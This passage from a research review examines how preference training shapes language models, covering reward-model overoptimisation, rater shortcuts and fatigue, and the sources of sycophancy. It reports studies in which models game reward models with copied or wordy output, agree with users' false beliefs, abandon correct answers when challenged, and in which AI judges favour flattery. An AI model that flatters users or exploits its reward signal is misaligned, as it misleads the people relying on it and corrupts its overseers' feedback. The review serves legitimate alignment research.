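where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline came later.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap between the two scores, so the larger policy didn't exploit the reward model more. That fits trial-and-error optimisation better than deliberate manipulation. The researchers thought their models, from the GPT-3 series, were too weak to attempt manipulation, and they warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

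*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted the results, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of people's. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score a policy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only about 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. Their theory implies that the KL divergence developers can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of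 comparisons.

The researchers also randomly reversed about a third of the labels and found the same slow growth, with a slightly looser fit. Random mistakes thus seem to average out, but the experiment couldn't test mistakes that raters share, because the gold judge was right by definition. Gao and colleagues give the same limitation for their own results, since they measured the gap between a reward model and its labels but not the gap between the labels and what people intend.

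A small addition to the invented example shows how the symptoms of the two gaps differ. Suppose one answer in a thousand, taken from the plain wrong ones, is repetitive nonsense in a format the reward model has rarely seen. The reward model predicts 95% approval for these answers, but real raters would approve only 5%. At β = 0.1, they make up less than 2% of outputs and do little harm. At β = 0.05, they make up 11%, and real approval is 68% instead of 76%. At β = 0.03, they make up more than half of all outputs, and the reward model predicts 88% approval while real raters would approve about 38%.

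Fresh labels would expose the nonsense but not the persuasive wrong answers, because raters approve of those too. To mislead people after training, an output must score well with the reward model, or training won't make it more common, and convince the person who reads it. Most exploits that survive do both, and their most likely source is a mistake that raters made often and consistently enough for the reward model to learn it from their labels.

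## Rater identity, habits and tiredness in the training labels

The labels a reward model learns from could reflect individual raters' habits, shortcuts shared across the workforce, or tiredness from a long shift, as well as judgements of quality.

### Recognising the person behind the data

The clearest evidence that a model can learn the habits of individual people comes from research on workers who wrote training examples. Researchers often build language datasets by paying a small group of workers to write many questions. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested whether a model trained on such data learns the workers' habits along with the task. The study used the language model BERT and three datasets. Two contained multiple-choice questions: OpenBookQA, with about 5,500 examples from 84 workers, and CommonsenseQA, with about 11,000 from 132.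 The third, MNLI, had about 400,000 pairs of sentences, and the model had to decide whether the first sentence implied or contradicted the second.

The researchers first attached the writer's ID to every example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The 1.7-point gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant. Knowing who wrote a science question shouldn't help anyone answer it, so the gains suggest that writers had personal habits that gave away the answer.

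Next, they removed the IDs and trained the model to recognise each dataset's five most productive writers from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA it did this well, with F1 scores (a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications) between 0.76 and 0.91. On MNLI, where more people shared the work more evenly, the scores were below 0.5.

In the last test, the researchers trained the model without the questions from a group of five less productive workers, then tested it on those questions. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with a random split of the same size for all five groups they tried. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

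To test whether unfamiliar workers simply write harder questions, Geva and colleagues took one productive worker at a time and moved between 10% and 30% of that worker's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the worker's other questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on both multiple-choice datasets, which difficulty alone can't explain. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed.

A rater who picks the better of two outputs reveals much less about who they are, because the choice carries at most one bit of information and a model wrote the text. The finding is more relevant when the same person writes the prompt and then judges the answers. If that person writes many prompts, the prompts might identify them as reliably as those exam questions identified their writers.

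The same held-out test would work for preference labels. A researcher would train a reward model on some raters' labels, test it on other raters' labels, and compare the result with that from a random split. A large drop in accuracy would show that the reward model had learned the tastes of particular people. A small drop would be harder to interpret, since the new raters might share the old ones' biases.

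Raters differ in their tastes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed substantively on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and attributed only 14% and 24%, respectively, to errors in the answers. Length played a part in 38% and 44%. Raters as a group tend to prefer longer answers, but individuals often disagree about how long an answer should be.

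Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one answer about as strongly when raters disagree as when they agree, even if the models are trained on every rater's label rather than just the majority's. The models therefore mostly lose the individual differences recorded in the labels.

### A shortcut that rewarded copying

Shortcuts that raters share are more likely to survive training. In an early case, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers working through the company Scale AI picked the best of four summaries at a time. After training on 60,000 such choices, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news.

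The labellers preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They slightly preferred summaries that just copied the first three sentences, a rule that needs no training. That rule beat the trained model 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news articles.

The labelling instructions partly explain the copying. The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries from each of the two datasets, they found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had only learned to imitate human summaries. This suggests that the labels pushed the model towards accuracy, which its developers had asked for.

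But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers so strongly preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that many labellers mainly checked for copying because it let them work quickly. The students whom Wen and colleagues asked to judge programs relied on a similarly quick check. Ziegler and colleagues also judged summaries differently from their labellers. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

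Copying also depended on the model's starting point. When the same kind of training began from a model that had already learned from human summaries, the resulting model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news. The labellers would have rewarded more copying, since they preferred the model that copied more in 80% and 74% of comparisons, respectively. This fits the formula for the optimised policy, which implies that a habit that starts out rare needs more optimisation to become common.

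The problem was harder to catch because the team collected labels while the model trained. By the time Scale's checks identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's choices. In a later project on summaries, described in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI closely tracked agreement between researchers and labellers and gave the labellers frequent feedback.

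The copying looks like the model fitting a bias its raters shared, but the evidence is incomplete. Nobody compared copied and uncopied summaries of equal accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the reward came from the shortcut. The researchers also didn't vary who was judging. Ziegler and colleagues warned against having the same workforce train and evaluate a model, because a high score may only mean that the model fits that workforce's quirks.

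### Confident wording and favourite words

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, changed the tone of answers to see whether it affected what people noticed. They gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and their instructions told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves as an estimate of the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with a factual error were:

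| Instruction to the model | Errors according to the researchers | Errors according to the crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| None | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Answer assertively | 24.6% | 2.2% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones by number of errors in exactly the wrong order. They marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most. They were not clicking at random, since in the first part of the study they caught the deliberately mismatched answer in over 97% of the checks that included one.

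The crowdworkers had trouble judging one quality at a time, though. They marked more factual errors in an answer if it responded to a different question, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement less true. People who had just gone through a list of possible errors also gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't seen the list. Because of this priming effect, developers can change what their labels reward by changing which questions come first.

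It is less certain that training on ratings from people who trust confident answers makes models more confident. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality score. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

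*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) suggested, from tests on Llama models, that RLHF contributes to the overuse of certain words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared versions of a small Llama model from before and after its training on instructions and preferences. Both versions continued almost 10,000 half-finished scientific abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words before this training and 51 times after it, while "underscore" rose from 4 to 125.

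For each of 30 topics, the researchers then chose two abstracts of about the same length, one with many of the words that had become more common and one with few. They left out "delve" and other words that people already associate with AI. They recruited participants in the Global South because companies often hire raters there, and 90% of the participants were in Africa. Participants preferred the abstracts with more of these words by 52.4% to 47.6%, a small but statistically significant difference.

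A preference that weak doesn't seem enough to explain the change in the model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it implies a reward gap of about 0.1, so optimisation with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the wordier abstract by about 2.6. The later Llama version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. If human preferences caused the whole increase, either Llama's raters had much stronger preferences than these participants or the optimisation was much stronger. Another part of the training could also have contributed.

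In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the phrase "rather than", which was seven times as common in a sample of language technology papers from 2026 as in papers from 2019. In two datasets with human preference labels, answers containing the phrase had 37% and 24% higher odds of winning a comparison, after controlling for length. In two datasets judged by GPT-4 models, the odds were about 1% lower and 9% higher.

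Those answers may have differed in other ways, so the researchers ran a more controlled test on four open reward models. Each model scored sentences containing a "rather than" clause and the same sentences with that clause replaced by a different one of equal length. All four scored the originals higher on average, and in 67% to 71% of individual cases.

Yet the same paper also reports contrary evidence from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. When the researchers had each copy write papers, the phrase was uncommon in every copy's output and no more frequent after preference training than before. Raters' liking for a phrase evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will come to overuse it. The same caution applies to stronger biases, such as the preference for answers that agree with the user.

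### Tiredness and drift

Careless labelling is common enough to worry about. Juzek and Ward excluded 158 of their 400 participants for failing attention checks, in which the text included an instruction to click a particular button. It is harder to show that people who start out careful become less careful as they go on.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) used precise records to test this. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. After a training round, they worked through seven batches over about two months. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 to 1.5 early on to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. The increase was consistent for two of the students and weaker for the third. The researchers interpreted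 it as a sign that the students were labelling without much thought.

Some long runs occur by chance, however. About 43% of the final labels were neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, and shuffling them would give an average run of about 1.6 labels. The early runs were a little shorter than that and the late ones a little longer. A modest change in the mix of tweets or labels could explain part of the increase without anyone being tired.

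A stronger sign of change is that agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The students also sped up from about 20 seconds a tweet to under 9, but this doesn't explain the fall in agreement, because the largest speed-up came while agreement was still high.

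Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that university deadlines spread the later work over more days. Students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may also have been sitting together, which might have made the early agreement unusually high. The labels became less consistent over time, but we can't tell from the records whether fatigue was the cause.

Zamaraeva and colleagues measured drift more directly in their study of "rather than". Two annotators read 1,000 uses of the phrase and marked the ones that annoyed them. In each of two batches, 40 early uses reappeared later, disguised as new items. The annotators gave these the same label 76% and 84% of the time, and few of the changes were into or out of "annoying". One annotator felt increasingly irritated by the task, but their rate of "annoying" labels stayed flat.

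The labels showed more sign of change between sessions. One annotator marked more uses as annoying in the second batch than in the first. The other's rate for 2026 papers was 11.5% over the two batches and 17.9% in a separate set labelled later. This looks more like growing sensitivity than tiredness. Both annotators helped write the study, so they had an interest in labelling carefully and may not resemble people paid per item.

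The two studies had only five labellers between them, and none was comparing a model's answers. But the studies suggest that the amount of drift depends heavily on working conditions. The repeated items show that a careful person can contradict themselves on a sixth to a quarter of items, with no clear trend over time. This inconsistency adds noise to the labels, but it largely averages out.

A change that affects many raters in the same direction would be a bigger problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful or distressing work could cause such a change. If raters under the same pressure all begin to favour the same kind of answer, they will still agree with one another, so the usual agreement checks won't detect the change. The Setswana students' labels, in contrast, diverged from one another.

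Their paper adds five predictions and a plan for an audit, but it doesn't demonstrate the effect. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and that much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers. Public preference datasets often include timestamps but rarely record how long a rater had been working or what the rater had just read.

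### What a policy can learn from tired raters

An invented example shows what tired raters would do to training if the hypothesis were true. Raters compare a short, correct answer with a longer one that contains a mistake. Alert raters prefer the correct answer 80% of the time. Tired raters miss the mistake and are impressed by the length, so they prefer the correct answer only 25% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from tired raters, the overall preference for the correct answer is

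0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 25% = 63.5%

The ranking reverses once tired raters give more than about 55% of the labels. The table below shows what happens to a model that starts out giving each answer half the time and then trains with β at 0.1:

| Labels from tired raters | Preference for the correct answer | Reward gap | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | almost 100% |
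| 30% | 63.5% | 0.55 | 99.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 73% |
| 60% | 47% | −0.12 | 23% |

When tired raters supply 30% of the labels, the reward gap between the correct and incorrect answers shrinks by more than half. The trained model still performs almost as well, because strong optimisation favours whichever answer has the higher reward, even if the gap is small. Once there are enough of these labels to reverse the gap, the same optimisation favours the incorrect answer.

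If alert raters prefer the correct answer with probability a and tired raters with probability b, the ranking reverses when the share of tired raters passes (a − 0.5) / (a − b). If the mistake were so subtle that alert raters preferred the correct answer only 55% of the time, a 17% share of tired raters would be enough. Tiredness therefore reverses the ranking most easily when alert raters only slightly prefer the correct answer.

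The reward model can't detect that there were two kinds of rater. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, prove that if an annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a perfectly fitted reward model recovers that annotator's underlying preferences. They also warn that the method could have trouble with a group whose views differ. In the example, the reward model matches a single rater who prefers the correct answer 63.5% of the time at any hour, though none of the actual raters behaves this way. The labels for this pair would look the same if every rater were alert but found the choice harder.

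In ordinary RLHF, the policy's input includes the prompt but not the rater's identity or the time of day, so raters' tiredness can affect the policy only by changing the average reward. This can make its answers wordier for everyone, but can't teach it to give wordier answers only to people at the end of a shift.

The shift can vary by prompt. If raters skim when they judge summaries of very long documents, the reward for those summaries will reflect skimming, and the policy may learn to summarize long documents less carefully. But it would be responding to the document's length, so it would be just as careless for a reader who checked every line.

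To show that tiredness affects training, researchers would first need a record of who gave each label and how long that person had been working. They could repeat the same comparisons at random points in a shift to see whether raters' preferences change, and whether they change in the same direction. They could then train two models on the same pairs, one with labels from early in the shift and the other with labels from late in the shift. If the second model won as much approval from tired raters as the first but made more mistakes, that would be good evidence that it had learned from the way tiredness changed raters' judgments.

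To show that a model responds to tired raters in particular, researchers would have to include a cue in the prompts, such as a note of how many hours the rater had worked, during both training and testing. They would then have to find that the model's answers became longer and less accurate when the note described a rater near the end of a shift.

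## Sycophancy: how much comes from raters' preferences

Prompts often reveal what the user believes. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, a model can learn to agree with whatever belief the prompt contains. This was the usual explanation of sycophancy for several years. Studies from 2026 attribute less of it to raters' preferences but differ on the other causes.

### The original case against raters

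In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested language models with prompts in which users described their background and opinions, then asked a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or language research. Larger models more often chose the answer the user would favour. Perez and colleagues suspected that human preferences were the cause, but their results did not clearly support this. Yao, Parihar and colleagues point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) that the large models in the 2022 study already agreed with users before any training on instructions or preferences, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

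In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The assistants praised the same argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often dropped correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

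To look for the cause, the researchers analyzed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human preference labels. GPT-4 marked how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and a statistical model predicted the human choice from these marks. The model was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

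Strong optimisation can still greatly amplify a small preference. With β at 0.1, a 56% preference for agreement would multiply the odds of an agreeing answer by about 11.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer that confirmed the misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation over the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

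Those crowdworkers were judging someone else's conversation, so no one was flattering them. They had no internet access and probably chose wrong answers because they couldn't tell which answer was right. This experiment is therefore evidence that people approve of persuasive errors, rather than that they enjoy agreement with their own views.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Generating up to 32 answers per prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Two kinds increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

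### How a lean in the labels changes the model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts that reveal a false belief and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

The first part of the argument takes the reward as given. In the formula for the optimised policy, training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight w = exp(r/β) and then rescales. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Then

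change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, w) ÷ average of w

with the covariance and the average both taken over the reference policy's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher weights. Since A has only two values, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p) × (average w if agreeing − average w if correcting) ÷ average of w

where p is the share of answers that agreed before training. The sign depends only on which group has the higher average weight. The size also depends on p(1 − p), which is close to zero if the model almost always corrected the belief to begin with.

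Suppose raters prefer any agreeing answer to any correcting one 55% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.2, and β is 0.1. A model that agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time before training will agree 65% of the time afterward, while one that started at 1% will agree 7% of the time.

Under weak optimisation, the change in agreement is roughly Cov(A, r)/β, so agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can determine whether agreement rises or falls. For example, suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 1%, which are excellent, have a reward of 2. Mild optimisation increases agreement, but once β falls below about 0.22, the model gives the excellent corrections so often that it agrees less than it did at the start.

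The second part asks where the reward gap comes from. Shapira and colleagues define a measure of bias for each prompt:

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that raters prefer a particular agreeing answer to a particular correcting one, and the average is over all such pairs. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the reward model fits them perfectly, B equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. Weak optimisation will then increase sycophancy on that prompt if B is positive.

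B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. If nine out of ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But B is about −0.09, so the average reward favours correction, because the logarithm gives the crude answer's heavy losses more weight than the other answers' narrow wins.

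The theorem assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can represent any preference, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues partly relax the second assumption by showing that the reward gap is at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting these comparisons and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The guarantee is weak for small biases. With probabilities between 10% and 90%, an average error of two percentage points lowers the bound by 0.22, which is more than the effect of a 55% preference.

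The mathematics also can't establish whether B is positive for real raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that B will be larger when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers, since that person may share the misconception, but they didn't test this. They instead measured reward by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scoring them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. Correcting answers had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40%. Because the two sets of answers came from different instructions, they may have differed in style as well as in agreement.

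They then generated several answers per prompt from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This matches the theory's prediction, but the test was easy to pass because they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and choose the answers.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief, where

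λ = β × log(average w if agreeing ÷ average w if correcting)

or zero if this is negative. In the 55% example λ is 0.2, which cancels the reward gap and keeps the model at its original 20%. Of all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference policy, this one stays closest to the ordinary RLHF result. To use it, developers need to know which prompts contain false beliefs and to detect agreement reliably, and a policy under optimisation may find agreement that the detector misses. The correction also leaves the original 20% in place, which is a serious limitation if most sycophancy comes from earlier training.

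### Reward models that exaggerate

The theorem assumes that the reward model copies raters' preferences exactly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how closely real reward models match those preferences. They used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to strengthen a single feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. For each feature, people compared 100 rewritten answers with the originals, and three judgements were collected per pair. The researchers then compared the majority choice with the choices of four open reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

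The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated weakly and negatively with human choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

The training data may be part of the explanation. In a sample of the reward models' training pairs where only one answer used jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have turned this weak association into a strong preference. A policy trained with these reward models would learn to write jargon that its readers don't want.

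The fault here lies with the reward model rather than the raters, so fresh labels would expose it. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which an answer with an exaggerated feature loses, and the reward model's average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. Such pairs would help with raters' own errors only if someone knew which answers should lose.

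Sycophancy didn't fit the general pattern. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it about as often or slightly less. They still disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs, so they must often have favoured flattery in different cases. After the extra training, this figure rose to 44.4% because the reward models had become more averse to flattery than people were. The language models acting as judges preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time. When developers use AI judges to write preference labels, a model could become sycophantic by learning the judges' preference for flattery, which human raters don't share.

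The flattery in these pairs was sometimes crude, though. One rewritten answer begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" People may be quicker to reject this than a well-argued defence of something they already believe.

### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models for sycophancy at each stage of training: pretraining on general text, instruction tuning on examples of good answers, and preference training. The models' developers had released copies from every stage.

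They used three tests. In the first, scripted users objected to correct answers about maths and medicine, with increasingly forceful arguments, and the score is how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The second was the opinion test from 2022, in which 50% would be neutral. The third measured how often the model validated users, avoided direct advice or accepted their framing when they asked about personal matters. Language models did the scoring. The results, in per cent, were:

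| Test | Model | Pretraining | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Objections | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Objections | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
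| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in four others. After instruction tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's opinion score, which rose by 11.7 points during a final round of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

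The 92% figure understates the importance of preference training on the opinion test, because a model with no leaning would already score 50%. Tülu 3's score rose from 72.1% after pretraining to 92.0% after preference training. Preference training accounted for 7.2 of those 19.9 points, or over a third, but for none of the increase in SmolLM3.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They compared each model's internal activity on answers that agreed with a user and answers that didn't, and called the average difference a "sycophancy direction". Adding this direction to the activity made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic but had little effect on OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each training example activated the direction. The average was similar for instruction examples and preference examples in two of the three models, but the models were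 trained on between 7 and 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples. The four datasets with the highest scores were all used for instruction tuning.

Volume is a poor guide to the effect of preference training, however, because this stage teaches a model the difference between a chosen answer and a rejected one. Yang and colleagues found that chosen answers scored as more sycophantic than rejected ones for all three models. Frontier models that had already been through preference training also wrote many of the instruction examples, so some of the sycophancy that appears during instruction tuning may have begun with those models' raters. The researchers acknowledge that they can't trace this.

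Yao and colleagues help explain why studies of training stages have reached such different results. They tested 13 copies of open models with multiple-choice questions and distinguished two quantities. The lead is how strongly a model prefers its own answer to another option, and the push is how much a user's suggestion reduces that lead. The answer changes only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Training after pretraining made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large, so a model could change its answer less often after that training even if the push were just as large.

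They found that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining. Models that had only been pretrained already moved further towards a professor's answer than towards the answer of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement, so some of what looks like deference is a response to seeing the option's letter.

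The tendency to give up an answer when the user objects mostly appeared after pretraining. When the user only expressed doubt, pretrained models usually kept their answers, while models with further training dropped more than half of the correct answers in which they had low confidence. This behaviour was already present after instruction tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. Yang and colleagues likewise found a decrease in Tülu 3 and an increase in OLMo 3.

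The two studies do conflict on pretrained models. In the objection test by Yang and colleagues, these models switched answers more than any later copy did. The scripted users in that test gave arguments and citations, and pretrained models often produce malformed replies that are hard to score. Yao and colleagues read off a single letter as the answer, which avoids the scoring problem but may not reflect how a model behaves in a longer conversation.

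### Labels, grading instructions and user profiles

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, since a model should agree with a user who is right. Agreement is inappropriate when the model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. An automated grader made these judgements, and matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 test items.

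They first applied the grader to three sets of human preference labels, including the one that Sharma and colleagues had analysed:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Difference | Difference for inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

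Raters do prefer agreeable answers, but much of this preference comes from cases where the user deserved agreement. But when users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference in favour of agreeable answers was +23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries to capture diverse values, it was −2.3. The bias isn't a fixed feature of human judgement, since it reverses between groups of raters.

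If raters often prefer responses that agree with users who are right, a reward model trained on their labels may learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it by training a model on the labels.

Their second experiment replaced raters with an AI judge. Claude Opus wrote grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without any mention of sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded it anyway, such as those for social harmony, which favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with instructions that emphasised the value, and again with instructions that favoured the opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the value was emphasised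 and 36.9% when the opposite was favoured. It was higher with emphasis for all 20 values, and the average difference grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000. However, the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy. When they used 20 random values, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement for some and reduced it for others.

The last experiment involved no training. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages in which a simulated user makes a doubtful claim, with or without a one-paragraph profile of that user first. The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference. A long conversation about science and maths slightly reduced agreement, while one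 containing personal details raised it by about 2 points, even if the details were about someone else.

These increases may be larger than real users would see, since the researchers wrote the messages to suit the profiles. A profile can also make a claim about the user's own life more believable, which would be a reason to agree more. But a 7-point change when the final message stayed the same shows that a model's agreement depends on the information it has about the user as well as on the claim.

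### Where the two accounts differ

Both papers find that preferred answers are somewhat more agreeable, but both reject the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. They differ first over what counts as sycophancy. Yang and colleagues' personal advice test can score emotional validation as sycophantic whether or not the user deserved it, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues would call some of that validation good advice. A model's scores of 74% on one measure and 22% on the other could therefore describe much the same behaviour.

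The two teams also differ over what to fix. Yang and colleagues want developers to act at every stage of training, beginning with how they choose data for pretraining and instruction tuning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing preference labels, checking the instructions given to AI judges and limiting the use of profiles when a task calls for correction. The evidence doesn't require choosing between these approaches. The first paper measures what happened in three training runs, and the second shows what grading instructions and profiles can do in settings designed to bring out the effect. Across the three open models, preference training increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others, as one would expect if the effect depends on the particular labels and judges.

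Neither paper isolates the effect of human raters on a finished model. Doing so would require training two copies of the same model, one on the original human labels and the other on labels rebalanced so that they no longer favor agreement with a false belief more often than they should. The difference in sycophancy between the two would be the raters' contribution. On present evidence, that contribution is probably real but modest, and it varies with who the raters are.

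### Whether agreeing with a user means modelling the user

Sycophancy partly supports the idea that models learn biases their raters share. Many raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and some reward models and training runs strengthen sycophancy, but it also appears in models before they are trained on human ratings.

Sycophancy also depends on who is judging, if the user counts as the judge. When Sharma and colleagues changed only whether the user liked an argument, the assistants changed their feedback. The assistants also became less accurate when users suggested wrong answers, so tailoring answers to the user made them worse by the intended standard. However, the users in these tests were simulated by sentences in a prompt and could not reward the model.

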